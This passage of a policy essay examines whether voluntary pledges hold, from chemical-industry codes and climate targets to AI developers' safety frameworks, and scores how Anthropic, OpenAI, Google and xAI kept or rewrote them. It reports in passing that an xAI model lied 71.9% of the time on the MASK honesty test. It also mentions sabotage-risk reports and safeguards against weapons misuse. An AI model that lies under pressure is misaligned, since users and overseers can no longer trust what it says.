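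| Study | Sample | Effect studied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Membership, on emissions | No faster improvement, and slower in some models |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership, on emissions | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than at comparable plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership, on accidents | 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants (69.3%) by one method, 0.66 fewer by another |
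| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification, on emissions | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification, on accidents | No significant effect |

The 15.9% estimate relies on a method for reducing selection bias, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrate with Dow Chemical in an earlier version of the paper. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so its later emissions are better evidence of the effect of membership. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads easily from one plant to the other.

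The accident results are the best evidence in the programme's favour. The two estimates differ more than fourfold, but both are reductions. A possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on neighbours. A code that spreads good practice can help companies do what is already in their interest. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's promise to protect its models from theft is more believable than its promise to prevent harm to strangers, because a theft would hurt the developer itself.

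The results of certification are more discouraging, because outside audits are a common remedy for weak promises. These auditors checked whether a company had a proper management system, not whether it polluted less. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI developer followed its own safety framework without establishing that it behaved safely, if the framework requires too little.

Nuclear power has a better record. American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail, concluded that it was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that there were fewer companies and that regulation had softened the competition between them. The institute could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the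 closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's later summary for the Tuck School of Business, likewise concludes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

### Climate targets that disappeared

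Responsible Care let companies choose their own goals, so it is hard to say how many kept their promise. Climate targets are easier to check. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets to cut their emissions by 2020. Each target had run for more than three years and covered most of the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

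Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their target and 88 (8.5%) missed it. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their target without disclosing the result. Finnair, for example, left its 2020 target out of its financial statements and set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Some of the vanished targets were probably met or replaced by more ambitious ones. Jiang and colleagues could use companies' other disclosures to work out the results for vanished targets that specified a total quantity of emissions, and 63% of those would have been missed. If that proportion held for all 320 vanished targets, about 118 would have succeeded, and the overall success rate would rise from 61% to 72%. Only 15% of the vanished targets disappeared in 2020 itself, so the pandemic explains little. Difficulty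 probably explains more, since 70% of companies in low-emission industries met their targets, compared with 56% in high-emission industries.

Companies faced almost no penalty for missing their climate targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after a failure, even though announcing the target had improved both media sentiment and environmental ratings. In 2025, 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, still disclosed a climate target, according to *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026).

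The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did about 6% and 4% worse than expected around the time of the news, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't prove that publicity caused this. But if journalists write only about companies that admit failure, companies that miss their targets have a reason to keep quiet.

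Targets disappeared more often in countries with a disclosure law. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there face more pressure to succeed, which makes missing a target worse for them than dropping it. To prevent this, a rule would have to make companies report what happened to every target they announced, including those they abandoned.

### From these records to AI

A cautious estimate is that 20% to 60% of donors who voluntarily pledge to give away most of a fortune will keep the pledge in full. That range covers the uncertainty about the 22 signatories who have died, and its upper end matches the survey of people who had promised a tenth of their income. Anthropic's founders have made a pledge that is harder to keep than either group's. Hilton's 77% comfortably satisfied the Giving Pledge but would have fallen short of theirs.

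Charities may still receive much of the money if the founders fall short, since Giving Pledge signatories who have died gave an average of 43% of their wealth after promising at least 50%. But the pledge's signatories made their money in oil, hotels, software and other industries, whereas the seven founders hold shares in the same company and have worked together for years. A crash in the company's share price, or a shared belief that the money would do more good later, could stop all seven from giving.

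The founders are also much younger than most of the signatories who have died. Mark Zuckerberg, who was 26 when he signed in 2010, is a closer match. His and Priscilla Chan's wealth has since grown by more than 4,000%, and Collins and colleagues don't count them as having given half. A young founder has decades to give the money away or to change his mind. Rapid growth is a poor excuse for missing a percentage pledge, because a founder can transfer 80% of his shares now, and later changes in their price won't alter that percentage.

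The climate study suggests that companies meet between 55% and 70% of specific, measurable targets, with the lower figure for difficult ones. There is no comparable rate for a general code such as Responsible Care, whose measured effect on pollution was either zero or harmful. Neither result is a good guide to whether an AI developer would halt a dangerous model, because the developer might have to withhold its most valuable product while a rival launched one, whereas a chemical company that kept its promise went on selling chemicals.

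Frontier AI developers are few enough to watch each other closely, which should help keep them to their pledges, as it did in nuclear power. But they compete much harder than regulated electricity companies did. Outsiders also have no equivalent of the emissions data that King and Lenox used, so anyone scoring AI companies has to rely heavily on what the companies publish. Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, a test for dangerous capabilities can become obsolete within months. Developers therefore have better reasons than Finnair to replace an old promise, and outsiders will find it harder to tell an honest update from a retreat. Partial compliance is also less reassuring for AI safety than for emissions. If 60% of companies meet their emissions targets, the air is cleaner than if none do, but a single failure to contain a dangerous model could outweigh the benefit of every promise that other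 developers kept.

The promises that held up best left less to the promiser's later judgement. Reactor operators knew that their own institute might report them to a regulator that could shut them down. Feeney's foundation began spending down all its assets in 2012 and closed in 2020. Buffett gave shares to the Gates Foundation each year on the condition that it give away the full value of each gift by the following year, on top of the legal minimum.

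## Studies that score companies against their safety pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to check whether AI developers keep their safety pledges. It scores 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

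### The White House commitments

The companies made eight commitments, which were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any on the market at the time, so it did not cover a new model that only matched those of a company's rivals. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Neither version specified how much testing, sharing or research would be enough.

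Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators they could score, keeping the original wording. This gave 480 company-indicator pairs. For each pair, they looked for evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every pair separately. They agreed on 363 (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

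One indicator concerns adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies had promised to publish "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Amazon's technical report on its Nova models described several kinds of adversarial testing but gave no results, so Amazon scored 0. Anthropic published results for Claude 3.5 and scored 1, though Amazon may have tested its models just as carefully.

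Each company's overall score was the percentage of the 30 indicators it satisfied. The average was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 indicators (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
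| Share safety information | 4 | 53% |
| Test models adversarially, with outside help | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting them. But one of the eleven, Palantir, gets credit for all three security indicators in the detailed scores, which would leave ten companies at zero and raise the average to 23%.

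The first seven signatories averaged 69% overall, and the eight that followed in September averaged about 43%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so the later start explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better.

The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other companies. Joining the forum earned a company two of the 30 points, because members share information there. Those two points account for about 7 of the 35 percentage points between the groups.

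### Do companies keep the promises that suit them?

Chemical companies seem to have followed Responsible Care most closely where it protected their own plants. If AI developers behave similarly, they should score best on the commitments that also serve their business.

The averages are a poor test of this. Marking AI-generated content scores highest mainly because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically. Anthropic got all four points that way. The seven companies that make such content still averaged 84%, and many of them follow a common industry standard. Weight security scores lowest, even though a thief who copied the weights would have the company's most valuable product. But companies have good reason to keep quiet about their defences, so the low score may be weak evidence of how strong those defences are.

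Two other results count against the hypothesis. Companies scored only 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, even though such rewards work better when more people know about them. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would be cheap and bring good publicity.

Public reporting allows a fairer comparison because it is the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything. Companies have much less excuse for secrecy there, although they could withhold dangerous details of their safety evaluations. The table shows how many companies earned each reporting point.

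| What the company published | All 16 companies | The six forum members |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 16 | 6 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 | 6 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 | 5 |
| Limitations | 12 | 5 |
| Risks to society | 7 | 4 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 | 3 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps sell it. Nearly all listed inappropriate uses, which may help a company disclaim responsibility when a customer misuses the model. Only five published safety evaluations, and only five published adversarial testing results. This fits the hypothesis, but much of the difference comes from companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are further from the frontier and may run fewer of these tests. Five of the six forum members published safety evaluations.

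The scores therefore support a modest version of the hypothesis. Companies publish a product's strengths more reliably than the results of tests that could count against it, and the difference is smaller among the leading developers. A company could still run every test and hide the results, or publish all the results and ignore them.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a more demanding set of promises at a summit in Seoul. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Each also promised to publish the details before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February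 2025.

The evaluation group METR keeps a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of the safety frameworks that AI companies have published. Around the time of the Paris summit, it included finished frameworks from ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had published only a draft, which it replaced in August 2025. Nvidia was also late, but a later edition of the list includes its framework.

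Four companies joined the original sixteen after the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a safety framework for severe risks.

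Ten of the original sixteen signatories (about 62%) eventually published the promised document, roughly the same as the share of companies that met their 2020 climate targets. That is disappointing, since writing a document is much easier than cutting emissions.

The list also can't show whether companies keep the more important half of the promise, which is to hold back a model that crosses a threshold. That half has no practical effect until a model crosses one, and each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and at least four of them date from 2026. Anyone scoring the company has to decide which version to score it against.

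### Rating the frameworks

A published framework may still commit the company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, rated the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, measuring them, reducing them and assigning responsibility for them. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary), giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

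Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an Emirati company, at 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The median score was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

These scores are low partly because the standard is so high. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The immaturity of the field therefore can't explain all of the shortfall.

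Companies scored lowest in areas that closely match the tests of a credible promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many of the thresholds depend on words such as "severe". Most frameworks let the company decide whether to pause. Seven of the twelve didn't mention internal audit, and no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to a roughly annual outside review, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", much like the audits of chemical companies.

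Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts gave letter grades. Not every expert graded every area, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

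No company scored above a C+ overall. Anthropic led with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral finished last with 0.33. The top three did much better at sharing information than at preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and the other two got a B-, but none of the three got above a D+ for preparing to control such AI. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause.

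The table compares the three sets of scores for companies that appear in at least two of them. It uses Wang and colleagues' detailed scores, which are slightly lower than the totals in their text for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
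| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 0.65 |

OpenAI can score 83% or 33% depending on the researchers' criteria, so the percentages mean little without them. The companies' order is more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for the eight companies in the first two columns (1 would mean an identical order). Some of this agreement may come from shared evidence, because both teams relied on companies' own publications. The third column isn't fully independent either, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks.

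### What a score leaves out

A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise quietly. Suppose a company keeps a share c of its promises and publishes evidence for a share d of those it keeps. A researcher who relies on published evidence then gives it a score of

c × d

The 17% average for weight security could arise because companies took one in six of the promised measures and disclosed them all, or because they took every measure and disclosed one in six. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. But because at least one company disclosed something on each security indicator, the researchers think the others could reveal more without harm.

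High scores can also mislead. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse. They did this to apply a consistent minimum standard to vague wording, and they question whether such broad commitments mean much. Stelling and colleagues award points for promising a process, regardless of its quality, so a company could score well for having danger thresholds even if it set them far too high or ignored them. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results its draft framework had promised.

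The Future of Life Institute looks at conduct as well as documents, but it can't verify most of what companies claim. It also gives companies credit on two of its 37 indicators for cooperating or agreeing with it. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still test its models well. These two indicators probably have little effect on the overall grades, since both belong to an area with eight other indicators.

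A company can even lose marks for being candid. In its survey response, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers criticised the delay, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI's rivals were any better, because no other company had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed the institute's 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began. Eight of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments had published accounts of what they had done. Companies that judge themselves against vague promises will tend to conclude that they kept them. Meta, for example, believed it had kept its promise to share safety information by publishing material about its models' capabilities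 and limits. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but got no point because it didn't say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page gives critics specific claims to dispute, though it doesn't prove that the actions were sufficient.

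Even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't show that the pledge changed what companies did. Unlike King and Lenox, Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and scored them only once. Some of those companies were already doing what they promised. Anthropic, for instance, had described adversarial testing of its models in 2022, the year before it made its pledge at the White House, so its points for testing are weak evidence that the pledge had any effect.

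The Seoul commitments offer better evidence of an effect because they had a deadline, the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published their first frameworks within about a week of it. The timing suggests that the pledge at least hurried them, though they might have published anyway because the European Union was preparing rules that would call for similar documents. Evidence that any of them held back a model because of the pledge is much harder to find.

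## What happened when safety pledges became costly to keep

To learn what a company does when a promise becomes hard to keep, somebody has to follow the promise from its wording to its outcome. Scores based on the company's published documents can't show this. The company may keep the promise at some sacrifice, keep it with little or none, amend it before it falls due, or break it. Amendment is the hardest outcome to judge. A company that drops a promise a month before it would have had to act hasn't broken it, but people who relied on the promise are no better off than if it had.

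### Anthropic's promises of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its RSP in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for more dangerous ones, such as a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

Two promises in that version later caused trouble. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's commitment to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic also said that the levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Defining ASL-4 would take some researchers' time, but a pause could make Anthropic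 lose its place at the frontier.

The first lapses were small, and Anthropic reported them itself. Its policy page lists the shortfalls it found after a year (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models meaningfully less safe, which is more plausible for the delay than for the gaps in testing.

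In version 2.0, published in October 2024, Anthropic changed the rules it had found hard to follow. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because testing every three months had led to rushed work, and it replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates. A model able to copy itself and survive on its own would now trigger further tests instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Each change had a sensible explanation, but together they set a pattern of rewriting rules that didn't fit Anthropic's practice.

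### Claude Opus 4 and the missing definition

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had told TIME that, based on the company's modelling, the model might help a novice make something like COVID. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included AI classifiers that screen questions and answers for weapons-related content, rewards for people who found ways around the safeguards, and tighter security for the model's weights.

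Anthropic kept this promise even though it could have avoided the burden by resolving the doubt in its own favour. But the burden was bearable, and when Anthropic (2026) looked back on the episode in announcing version 3.0, it described the costs to its operations as "reasonable". The launch went ahead, so the episode provides little evidence about whether the company would have withheld a model that it couldn't make safe.

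On the day of the launch, Obsolete reported that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that Anthropic had not published them.

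The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supports Obsolete on this point. In version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic decided "not to maintain a commitment" to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The version 2.1 note on Anthropic's policy page mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

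Anthropic dropped the promise 52 days before the launch that would have tested it, and may already have broken it by then. By Obsolete's account, the tests were due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, and Anthropic may well have begun training Claude Opus 4 before 31 March. The company could answer that it had no ASL-3 model until its tests suggested one, but then a developer could delay the deadline by delaying the tests.

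Anthropic made another change on 14 May, eight days before the launch. It had promised that ASL-3 security would protect a model's weights against most kinds of thief, excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack was more likely to come from one of many users who had got round the safeguards than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but the change would also have been convenient if Anthropic's defences against insiders weren't ready, and eight days gave outsiders little chance to find out whether that was the reason.

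### The end of the unilateral pause

By early 2026 Anthropic was approaching a different threshold, for AI that could do AI research. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Keeping this promise didn't require Anthropic to give up a product.

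Two weeks later Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP and dropped its commitment to pause. The old policy required Anthropic to pause if it reached a new level of capability before it had the required safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now presents some of those safeguards only as recommendations for the whole industry, including Security Level 4, a demanding standard that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

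Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The unilateral pledge in the two-developer game had the same weakness.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had expected its thresholds to give clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but better models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the American government had moved away from safety rules and towards competitiveness.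 RAND had concluded that the highest of its own security standards was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that any company would pass. It said this would undermine the policy's spirit. It dropped the promise openly instead, and it deserves some credit for that.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped design the original policy, defended the change by arguing that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and adds that Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a promise that is hard to keep can bias the measurements it depends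 on. That supports loosening the promise, but it supports having someone other than the developer do the measuring at least as strongly.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard the change to its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken commitment, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he grants that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this.

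In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. He had been complaining that Anthropic was advancing the state of the art, which he thought it had promised not to do. He says the employees disputed that Anthropic had made that promise and told him to hold the company to the policy instead.

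This is one person's memory of private conversations, and employees don't always describe their employer's policies accurately. But if he remembers correctly, Anthropic used the pledge to reassure a critic when keeping it required little sacrifice, and later relied on a right to revise it that its employees hadn't emphasised. This could have happened without anyone lying, because the employees may have believed what they said, as one would expect from time inconsistency.

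Strictly speaking, Anthropic amended its pledge to pause before it had to act on it. It said in the new policy that it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and carrying on. The change also had no obvious legal consequences. Gallagher points out that Anthropic had already written a separate, much less detailed document to satisfy California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

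### What replaced the pause

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

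If three companies were equally advanced and one were careless, Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor rivals who were all careful, so its promise to delay wouldn't apply. The promise also wouldn't apply if Anthropic couldn't tell how its rivals were doing, and it admits that it will often lack that information. In April 2026 it clarified that it was still free to pause in other circumstances, but every company is free to do that.

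Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and not every revision loosened it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it cut material from a public risk report, but allowed it to limit the complete version to 200 employees. Previously, Anthropic had to share a complete version with all staff with ordinary clearance.

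Anthropic also narrowed the AI research threshold in version 3.4. The threshold is not crossed if AI tools make researchers much faster but other obstacles slow them down by as much, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. It is crossed only if the pace of progress in AI capabilities as a whole doubles, with automation a plausible cause, or if AI could entirely replace the company's researchers and engineers.

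Anthropic crossed the revised threshold four months later. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

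On 10 November Anthropic amended its IPO prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. That Anthropic met the threshold so soon counts against a suspicion that it had redefined it in July so that it would never reach it.

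Before the February rewrite, Anthropic had to stop if it reached such a threshold without the required safeguards. Now it must delay only in the two situations described above, and it must get an outside review if it cuts important material from its risk report. Anthropic removed the unconditional pause about eight and a half months before it would have needed to ask whether the pause applied. Nobody can say whether it would have had to stop, because it never fully defined the safeguards for the higher levels.

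Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Dario Amodei said the company had done so "proactively", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. His essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as ones it hopes "to formalize over time".

Alongside the rewritten policy, Anthropic publishes goals that it calls non-binding. One was to build an internal system that found weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after starting with only moderate confidence. Non-binding goals can evidently lead to useful work, though this one was easier to meet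 because it didn't require turning away customers.

### OpenAI's computing power and its rivals

In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was less precise than the figure made it sound, because OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it had secured or how it would spread the 20% over those years.

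The promise also became easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because it was for a fixed amount of computing power. If the company's total increased tenfold, the promised 20% would be only 2% of the new total. Yet Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

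On the reported evidence, OpenAI broke its promise. The four years had not run out, but that is a weak defence because the team that was promised the computing power no longer existed. The evidence comes mostly from unnamed people, however, and outsiders can't check how a company divides its computing power, so OpenAI could have disproved the reports only by publishing figures.

OpenAI amended another promise that could become hard to keep. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

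Critics saw the clause as an invitation to race to the bottom, and OpenAI could use it that way, because it alone decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. But the clause is stricter than Anthropic's present rule in one respect. OpenAI's requirements stay in force unless it confirms that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only if it has good evidence about its rivals. So if neither company knows what its competitors are doing, OpenAI is still bound by its requirements, but Anthropic isn't bound to delay.

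OpenAI has also interpreted its framework generously without amending it. Gallagher describes its February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. That classification seemed to require safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

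Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI's narrower reading is a good example of what Schelling described, retreating from a commitment by reinterpreting it. OpenAI may sincerely have meant the narrower rule, but no independent body could decide what the wording meant before the launch, so OpenAI's reading prevailed.

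### Google's late report and xAI's honesty limit

Google broke a promise that was much easier to keep. It had agreed at the White House to publish reports on significant new models when it released them. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations, until 16 April. Obsolete calls Google's first attempt "light on details". Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. If a company can call a release experimental while the public uses the model, it can postpone its report indefinitely.

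A similar dispute arose in February 2026. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. It then released a version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. Google has not confirmed this, but if she is right, the company cited evaluations of the wrong model.

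xAI made an unusually clear promise. In its August 2025 framework it set a limit based on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. xAI would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on this test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time.

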